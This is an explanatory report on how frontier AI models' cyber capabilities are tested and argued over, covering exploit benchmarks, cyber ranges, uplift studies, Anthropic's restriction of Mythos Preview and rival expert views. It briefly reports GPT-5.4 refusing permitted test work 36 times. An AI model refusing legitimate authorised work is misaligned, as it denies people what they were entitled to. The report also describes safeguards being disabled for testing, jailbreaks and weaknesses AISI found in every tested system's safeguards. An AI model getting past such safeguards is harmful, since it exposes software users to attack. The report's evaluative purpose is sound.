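# How Claims About the Cyberattack and Cyberdefence Abilities of Frontier AI Models Are Tested, Contested and Decided

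## What cyber evaluations measure and who runs them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and people use them to write software, among many other things. A model that can write code can also look for mistakes in it, and some mistakes let an outsider take over a computer. Cyber evaluations test how far a model can get with this kind of work. Developers use the results to decide who may have access to a model, and governments use them to judge its implications for national security. People argue about the results a good deal, and quite often they are arguing about different things.

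### Finding, exploiting and attacking

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a network that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it take different skills, and many vulnerabilities can never be exploited. Carrying out a whole attack takes more again, because the attacker has to complete many linked steps, such as reaching the target, breaking in, getting past internal defences, finding something worth taking and leaving before anyone responds.

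Models do not improve at every cyber skill at the same pace. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of a new Anthropic model by Anthropic's own staff. The company's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when staff reran the experiment. It also found many flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It did build exploits for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

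Models can also be better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the research, cites an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 on serious vulnerabilities that were already public. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when given the description from the vulnerability's CVE (its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), but only 7% when it had to find the flaw without it. Models also report flaws that do not exist, known as false positives, so their reports must be checked before they can be counted as vulnerabilities.

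An exploit is usually far from a complete attack. Exploit tests often reserve their top score for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private security company Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built an exploit that ran code inside a common browser. But the testers had turned off the sandbox, which separates web content from the rest of the computer, and under ordinary settings this exploit alone would not have completely compromised the browser. OpenAI's own rules treat building exploits and carrying out whole attacks as separate skills, either of which can place a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, build working exploits for zero-days (vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-protected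 real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Testers use different tests for different skills. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry an attack through many linked steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a range called The Last Ones because even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps.

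Attackers and defenders both use these skills. Somebody has to find a flaw before anybody can repair it, and a working exploit may be the only convincing proof that the repair is urgent. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that they might have dismissed as harmless from reading the code, because standard protections normally block that kind of attack. Only the exploit showed that the protections did not apply there. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems for much the same reason. Defensive work can also help attackers, because a published repair shows where to find the flaw on machines that don't yet have the repair. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working alone, which also made the model better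 at repairs. A high score on an attack test is therefore also some evidence of defensive ability, but it does not measure whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

### Four claims that disputes run together

When people disagree about whether a model is dangerous, they may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Capability: the model can do the task in a test.
2. Uplift: people do better at the task with the model than without it.
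3. Marginal risk: the model adds risk beyond what existing tools and models already make possible.
4. Harm: releasing the model will lead to real damage.

Tests bear most directly on capability. Siddik defines "cyber-capable" by the tasks a model can perform, not by its deployment or any later harm. A capability result holds only for the conditions of the test. These include the scaffold (the tools, prompts and checking steps around the model), elicitation (the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability) and the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt), which limits how long it can work. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it reached the limit. A failure under such conditions is fairly weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. High scores are less useful when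 a test is saturated, meaning that the best models do so well that it no longer separates them. Carlini and colleagues turned to hunting for zero-days in real software partly because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated their older tests.

Uplift is a claim about people, so measuring it requires human participants and a comparison group. Researchers call such experiments human uplift studies. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe them as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial, and draw on interviews with 16 practitioners to set out the many problems that can arise in running one. For example, in a virology study described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet.

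For cybersecurity a good deal of the talk about uplift rests on anecdote. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. It is hard to believe that those engineers would have got there in a night on their own, so the story does suggest large uplift. But there was no comparison group, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. Nor can one read uplift off a test in which the model works alone. An outside firm got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, although that model almost never built exploits unaided in Anthropic's tests. Agreed methods are still some way off. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a call by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for comments on a first draft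 of such methods, open until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write where they used to write AI.)

Marginal risk compares what a person can do with a model to what they could do with everything else already available, rather than to what they could do without the model. A new model might turn a novice into a competent attacker. If an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) already does nearly the same for that novice, the new model provides great uplift but adds little risk. The baseline shifts as other tools become available, so a model that adds a lot of risk in the month of its release may add hardly any a year later, even if it has not changed.

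Estimating harm means forecasting who will want to attack, whether they will use AI when a stolen password would be enough, and how quickly defenders will patch their systems. AISI warns that its evaluations do not capture everything that will shape real-world impact, and it is hard to see how any test before release could.

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from answering one of these claims with evidence about another. For example, one person may report that a model took over a simulated network and another may reply that no wave of attacks has followed, and both can be right. A sceptic who shows that a smaller, older model finds the same bug makes a good point about marginal risk but, if anything, strengthens the case that AI models can find such bugs.

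### Who runs the tests

Developers' own teams test the models first and know them best. Carlini and colleagues belong to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and OpenAI tests its models against the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. But these teams work for companies that sell the models, and outsiders cannot always check what they report. When Anthropic described its Mythos findings, it withheld the details because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched.

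AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 and had covered more than 30 by the time of its *Trends Report*. Its evaluations use capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and uplift studies. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name, but it did most of its published work as CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased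 models. It also assesses Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Private companies, as well as developers and governments, test models. Irregular, which runs an evaluation called FrontierCyber, is one of OpenAI's outside testing partners. XBOW sells an AI system for penetration testing and reports how new models perform inside it, so its results measure the model and XBOW's software together.

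Academic groups mostly contribute benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that other people can run. Cybench has 40 professional capture-the-flag tasks, NYU CTF Bench has about 200 from a student competition, and ExploitGym has 898 cases in which a model must turn a known trigger for a flaw into a working exploit. Siddik cautions against comparing scores across such benchmarks because their tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success differ.

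### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Companies try to prevent misuse of their public models with safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits. When a model refuses a task because of these safeguards, a tester learns very little about whether it could have done the task. NIST explains that developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says it also lowers safeguards in some outside tests to measure "underlying capability" rather than how its public models ordinarily behave.

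A model's underlying skill matters because its safeguards can fail. By late 2025 AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, though finding them took its experts far longer in some systems than in others. Someone who stole a model's parameters could also run it without its filters.

A test with safeguards off estimates what the model could do for someone who had got past them. The estimate may well be too low, because elicitation is never perfect. It does not show that an ordinary subscriber could get the same help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) includes this warning with its report that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range with their cyber safeguards disabled. Assessing the public product requires a second test, of the safeguards themselves. AISI ran one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, separately from its capability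 tests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The distinction between the tested model and the product is not always clear. Some customers get more access than the public does. For example, OpenAI's published exploit results for GPT-6 Astra reflect a special form of access called Daybreak Blue, not the default configuration. For an open-weight model, the distinction nearly disappears because anyone who downloads it can try to remove the safeguards.

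### The decision that made the subject prominent

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that such abilities would soon reach people less committed to using them safely. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic provided the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It later invited about 150 more. In effect Anthropic had made all four claims at once, but most of the evidence it published that day concerned capability. AISI's tests soon confirmed that the model could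 take over a small, weakly defended network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, concluded that the threat Anthropic had described was still an open question. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for and which include a successor model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

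## Four views of what frontier models add to attack and defence

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview divided computer security experts. They hold roughly four views, and some people hold more than one. Almost everyone involved stands to gain sales, reputation or influence over policy from being right. These interests matter because much of the evidence is hard for outsiders to check, but they don't make any of the views wrong.

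### Attack capability has jumped, so access should come in stages

Carlini and colleagues call Mythos Preview "a watershed moment for security", pointing first to how quickly models have improved. By their account, language models could exploit only fairly simple vulnerabilities a few months before the release, and could identify only trivial ones a few months before that. They expect models with similar abilities to become widely available, because the skill came from general progress rather than special training, and they see no sign of a plateau.

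Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become a standard tool of defence "eventually", as fuzzers did, and do not think that attackers will win in the end. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. When they first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. Carlini and colleagues worry about the period before language models become a standard defence. Given a public CVE entry and the matching patch, Mythos Preview can produce a working exploit with no human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. This exposes anyone who is slow to install patches. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, adds that AI appears to sharpen an old asymmetry, in which defenders must patch everything while an attacker needs only one success.

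If attackers may lead for a while and defenders later, it makes sense to give defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did. This works only if defenders can repair a useful share of the flaws before general release and attackers don't get a comparable model elsewhere in the meantime.

Carlini and colleagues admit that their secrecy about unrepaired flaws makes some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the documents they withheld. Once they release a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that they had the document in April. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

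British officials support the premise about speed. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that AISI found the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete on their own was doubling about every five months. In WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the government told business leaders that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and told organisations to improve their defences with "10 times urgency", according to Manthorpe (2026) in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*.

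Horne is less alarmed than those phrases suggest. In the same interview he said that he did not currently consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more vulnerabilities. He has also said, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*, that such tools could strengthen defence overall if they are properly secured. The government's letter told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones. The officials' statements therefore support preparing quickly more than they support restricting access.

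Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view. It set prices for Project Glasswing participants at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and its business benefits from a reputation for building powerful models and handling them carefully. AISI and the NCSC sell nothing, but warning people is a large part of the NCSC's job, and AISI relies partly on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

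### The claims are exaggerated, and exaggeration sells

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, an open-source data-transfer program that much other software depends on. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reported that Mythos had found exactly one vulnerability in curl. He called the April launch "An amazingly successful marketing stunt for sure" and concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing", though he allowed that he could speak only for curl. *Mythos and Legends* (2026) quotes this conclusion, along with the makers of wolfSSL, another project, who thought that Mythos did live up to the hype on their own code. Stenberg has a stake in the question because, as a maintainer, he has to deal with whatever AI tools report. He closed curl's programme of cash rewards for bug reports after a run of worthless AI-written ones.

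The security writer Bruce Schneier has made the fullest case over several essays. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic". Four days later, he and David Lie argued more carefully in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the public has seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but it did not report how often the model's unfiltered output flagged sound code as vulnerable. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, which would make it much less useful to a novice attacker. Schneier and Lie also object to a private company deciding alone whose software gets defended first, and ask for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

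Schneier later became blunter about Anthropic's motives. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* suggested that restricting the model "makes a virtue out of necessity", because it is very expensive to run and Anthropic did not appear to have the resources for a general release. The article added that hinting at abilities without proving them is a good way to raise a company's valuation. By June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier was calling the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true". Schneier is reportedly an adviser to AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding vulnerabilities.

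Within days of the launch, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He pointed out that the testers had turned off sandboxing, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified set-up, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. Two months later, by his account, Anthropic added some guardrails and put the model on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus described this as part of a routine of "Scare, hype, release" that began in 2019, when OpenAI described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Some of the people behind that announcement now lead Anthropic.

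The computer scientist and author Cal Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities is not new, since GPT-4 was exploiting known ones in 2024 and Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. He sees a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark as solid, incremental progress. He would therefore give almost no weight to what AI companies say about their own models until someone independent has checked it.

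NewsX's *Mythos drama* quotes a post of 9 April by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." His doubts about Mythos are consistent with his view, reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, is a bet on that view.

These sceptics are not fully independent of one another, because a good part of their view rests on the work of one company, AISLE. In an AISLE experiment, small open-weight models recovered much of Anthropic's published analysis once they had the relevant code. LeCun was replying to AISLE's post about the experiment, Schneier relies on it, and Newport counts it twice, because one of his sources was only repeating AISLE's result.

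People who hold the second view still think there is something to fear. Schneier writes that "the truth is scary" and that the people who are panicking are right about the problem, if not the date. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint" and wanted governments to oversee releases, partly because outsiders cannot tell a justified warning from an advertisement. In its strongest form, the second view holds that a company's selected successes can't establish how dangerous its product is, and that the company should not be the one to decide what should be done about it.

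### Capability belongs to the whole system

AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, accepts that the results Anthropic described are real but disputes the explanation. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he divides security work into separate jobs: scanning a large body of code for places worth examining, spotting a flaw, checking that it is real and serious, repairing it and, for some purposes, building an exploit. Models perform unevenly across these jobs. A model that does well on one flaw may fail badly on another, and no model was best in all his tests.

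From this Fort argues that the quality of the model is only one of the things that matter, along with its price, its speed and the security expertise built into the scaffold. A cheap model can examine everything, while the owner of an expensive one has to choose where to point it. He says a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere do better than one brilliant detective who must guess where to start. Anthropic also used a scaffold, which ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws and checked the model's findings afterwards. Fort concludes that "the moat is the system, not the model", where a moat is whatever stops competitors from catching up.

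He gave the models isolated pieces of code, sometimes with hints, and does not claim that they could find and exploit the same vulnerabilities unaided. He grants that building difficult exploits may still require a frontier model, but thinks this matters less to defenders, who mostly need to find, check and repair flaws. He worries that organisations will wait for a restricted model when they could start with the ones they have.

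AISLE also has a commercial incentive to reach this conclusion because it sells a system, while Anthropic has the opposite incentive because it sells a model. AISLE's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* advertises that the company has matched Mythos at finding zero-days and sometimes surpassed it, and that customers can run its product under their own control.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) make an academic version of the argument in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a paper from Norway. They hold that offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. They argue that scores for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) can overstate harm by counting refusals as successful attacks. They also argue that when a model succeeds inside an elaborate scaffold, the usual scoring method counts the scaffold's work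 as the model's. They support both points with experiments on their own open-source framework.

Their main example is the US government's use of export controls in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. As Anthropic understood it, the government acted because of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Riegler and colleagues point out that this finding described a model given a particular prompt for a particular task. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and there was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak had added. The government still restricted the models themselves, because it had no other tool.

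They call restricting a model "necessary but not sufficient" and, unlike Fort, do not suggest that the importance of restricted models is overstated. They want whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do to be responsible for assessing it. In their experiments, that was whoever built the scaffold, a role that the EU's AI Act does not clearly cover. They are researchers at public institutes and universities with no evident product to sell, but the remedy they propose includes their own measure of harm.

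### Open access helps defenders, and limits need evidence

Joshua Saxe, who describes a long career in security and regular attendance at AI policy meetings since 2022, reacted to the June order with dismay. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, blamed policy discussions that include too few people who have defended a network. In July, Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, summed up his position as a list of points. For closed models, the ones that companies run on their own machines, the argument goes roughly like this:

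1. Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so what matters is who adopts them faster and uses them better.
2. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation they choose. Extra vulnerabilities add little to that, while defenders, who are losing, have a lot to gain.
3. Attackers have an alternative. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove their safety training and then train them further for attack.
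4. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models in any case, because the companies watch for abuse and block it.
5. Restricting closed models therefore takes useful tools mostly from defenders.

He concludes that companies should offer frontier cyber abilities widely, while monitoring their use and responding quickly to abuse. He wants to reach people such as junior security engineers, graduate students and open-source enthusiasts, whom a scheme built around large companies would tend to leave out.

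Saxe argues separately for releasing stronger American open-weight models. He accepts that such releases could give attackers more capability "in the shadows", since nobody can monitor a downloaded model. But he thinks it would be far worse if most of the democratic world came to run its computers with models under the indirect control of the Chinese government. He also doubts that anyone could stop these abilities from spreading, since that would take more cooperation between the United States and China than he expects.

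For now, Saxe wants the burden of proof to fall on those who would restrict frontier models, in effect demanding evidence of marginal risk. He recalls the fights over encryption in the 1990s, over fuzzers, and over Metasploit and Kali Linux, two collections of tools that both security testers and attackers use. Each time, he says, people raised the same fear and openness turned out to be right. Carlini and colleagues also draw on the history of fuzzers, but to argue for care during the transition. Saxe says it may one day make sense to lock down a frontier model, and that he will say so if the evidence supports it.

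Large companies also argue for open-weight models. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the three companies were among the signers of a public letter of 24 July, which urged the United States to build its own "strong, open ecosystem" rather than ban such models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run all kinds of models, Meta has released open-weight models, and Palantir builds products on other companies' models. Saxe himself speaks for a profession that would like better tools and fewer refusals.

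### Where the views part

The four groups agree on more than their tone suggests. All of them accept that current models find real vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues, Schneier and Saxe all expect, or at least hope, that defenders will come out ahead in the long run. Their disagreements come down to six questions:

1. Are the scores valid? Anthropic's case needs the jump in test results to reflect a jump in real ability. Newport sees a modest gain on a test that developers can tune their models to pass, and Marcus sees a test made easier than real life.
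2. Where does the skill lie? If most of it is in the scaffold, withholding a model achieves less than Anthropic hopes. If finding the right place to look and building the exploit both depend on the model, Fort's cheap detectives cannot replace it.
3. What do real findings show? Stenberg got one low-severity vulnerability, whereas Anthropic counted thousands of serious ones across other software. Both counts depend on how thoroughly people had already searched the code and on who decides what qualifies as a vulnerability.
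4. What does open release add? Saxe's argument about closed models depends on attackers already having something nearly as good. The further open-weight models trail, the more time staged access buys, and the more a new open release might hand to attackers.
5. Who gains, and when? Even Schneier has pointed both ways on the short term. In April he thought that AI made it easier to find and fix a flaw than to find and exploit it. In May he thought exploiting seemed the easier of the two, and noted that many systems never get patched.
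6. What do incidents prove? Saxe argues that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, a surge of breaches would have appeared by now. Someone who holds the first view can answer that the most capable models were under restriction for part of that time, or that the surge is late. Attackers also try not to be seen, although Saxe doubts that they could hide an increase of that size.

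## How the tests are built and what they have found

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to do to get it. The public tests range from small puzzles to simulated company networks on which a model works for a day or more. Their designers decide what to tell the model at the start, what to count as success and which of the usual defences to leave running. These decisions can change a score as much as switching to a new model does, and they explain some results that otherwise seem to conflict.

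### Capture-the-flag suites

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. For recent models it averages the success rate over five runs, allowing up to 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. Scoring needs no judgement because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

According to AISI, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. gentic.news reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5, so it would be unwise to rank these two models on this test.

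Puzzles leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained why the institute went from adapting public puzzles to building whole networks of its own. In Ghanem's account, the puzzles lacked realism and complexity and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. A model playing capture-the-flag can also safely assume that there is a way in, unlike someone attacking a real network.

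The best models now have little left to gain on many small tasks. Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks in three areas, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026. It also scored 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%, but only 52% in evasion, up from 51%. Evasion normally means avoiding detection during an attack, and hardly any of the larger tests include anyone monitoring for attacks, so they provide little evidence about this skill.

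### Exploit benchmarks

An exploit benchmark starts with a known vulnerability. The simplest test is whether the model can make the program crash. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, mainly scores models this way. A crash proves that the model has triggered the flaw, but not that it could go on to take control of anything.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far a model can get towards exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome and many other browsers. It divides exploitation into 16 steps, from running the faulty code to arbitrary code execution. V8 is hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300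 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action. A program checks most steps against secret values that change every time, so a model can't earn credit for those steps by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

Lee and Brumley tested nine models, eight of them public. Results for three of the nine are below, shown as the number of flaws (out of 41) on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs.

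| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reached memory beyond that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 |

If the benchmark had stopped at triggering the flaw, Mythos Preview would have had a clear but unremarkable lead. At the highest level, arbitrary code execution, it leads 18 to 0. GPT-5.5 did reach that level once, when Lee and Brumley ran it inside OpenAI's own coding tool. None of the other public models did so under any conditions. They generally didn't run out of turns, which suggests that they lacked skill rather than time.

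ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find the flaw, since the patch reveals its location. It also covers only one program, the browser's engine, and not the rest of the browser. Taking the best of three runs shows what a model can do at its best, not what it usually does. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the flaws it could fully exploit, so its best results on those flaws were fairly typical.

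*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has far more variety, with 520 cases from ordinary applications and libraries, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that retrieves a secret it has no permission to read. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the exploit relied on a different flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two judges against human experts on 58 attempts. One agreed with the experts every time, and the other disagreed twice.

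With standard defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 cases, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. Mythos Preview also retrieved the secret in a further 69 cases, and GPT-5.5 in a further 90, but these were rejected because the models used a flaw the testers had not assigned. Rejecting them makes sense if the aim is to compare models on the same flaw. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the official scores understate what the models could do to these programs. Some of the programs are old versions, and the models may already have known about their other flaws.

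Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful cases with the standard defences turned on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. Marcus had complained in April that Anthropic's testers had switched protections off. He was right to care about this, given how far the counts fell, but a good number of exploits still worked.

The defences also help to explain why GPT-5.5 looks close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym but far behind it on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley left V8's protections on in ExploitBench, whereas ExploitGym's main results come from runs without them. On ExploitGym's V8 cases, Mythos Preview scored 38 and GPT-5.5 scored 27 without defences. With defences, they scored 17 and 3, which is much more like the ExploitBench result. On the Linux cases, GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12 without defences and by 8 to 3 with them, so it isn't clear that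 either model was the better exploiter in general.

A low score on ExploitGym can have several causes. Opus 4.7 had fewer successes than the older Opus 4.6 (7 versus 15) because it often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times on safety grounds, even though the testers had official permission to run it without the usual filters. A short time limit can also lower a score. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped finding them within thirty minutes. The highest possible score is unknown because some of the flaws may not be exploitable. All the models' runs combined solved 239 cases.

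Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters turned back on. The filters stopped every attempt, 88% of them before the model had taken any action. The test used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show whether the filters would stop a user who tried to get around them.

Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra overtook these scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview's 157 cases come to 17.5%. OpenAI may have used a different time limit, but the increase is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The original ExploitBench no longer separated the best models, so a version was rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

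### Zero-day tests on real software

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both specify which flaw the model should use, but Irregular's FrontierCyber does not. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or prescribed route, and each sets a security objective that Irregular can verify. Some challenges require the model to discover a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration.

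GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On the challenges Irregular predicted would be Easy, Astra's success rate was 63% and Sol's was 14%. The rates were 30% and 15% on Medium challenges, and 39% and 17% on Hard ones. The difficulty predictions look rough, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but Irregular's assessment doesn't give the number of Elite challenges, so it is hard to judge how much that result shows.

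Success on FrontierCyber can expose flaws in real products. GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let someone with network access run commands on the server. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. Irregular is reporting these flaws to the products' makers and has published no technical details. Withholding the details is responsible, but it means outsiders cannot yet check the findings.

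Irregular concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It added that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

A FrontierCyber objective can be narrow, such as getting code to run in one program. Irregular tests longer operations with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten scenarios in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from its own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

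### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones for the same purpose. The model starts with access to a simulated company network but no map of it. It has to explore the network, move between its parts and take it over completely, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI records how many steps the model completes, so a failed run still yields information.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, a little past halfway. Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 runs according to gentic.news and 3 according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten runs per model, a difference of one run matters little. A newer version of Mythos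 Preview later finished in 6 of 10.

AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the industrial part, so the test measured very little of its skill with industrial equipment. According to Yellow, the newer version completed this range in 3 of 10 runs.

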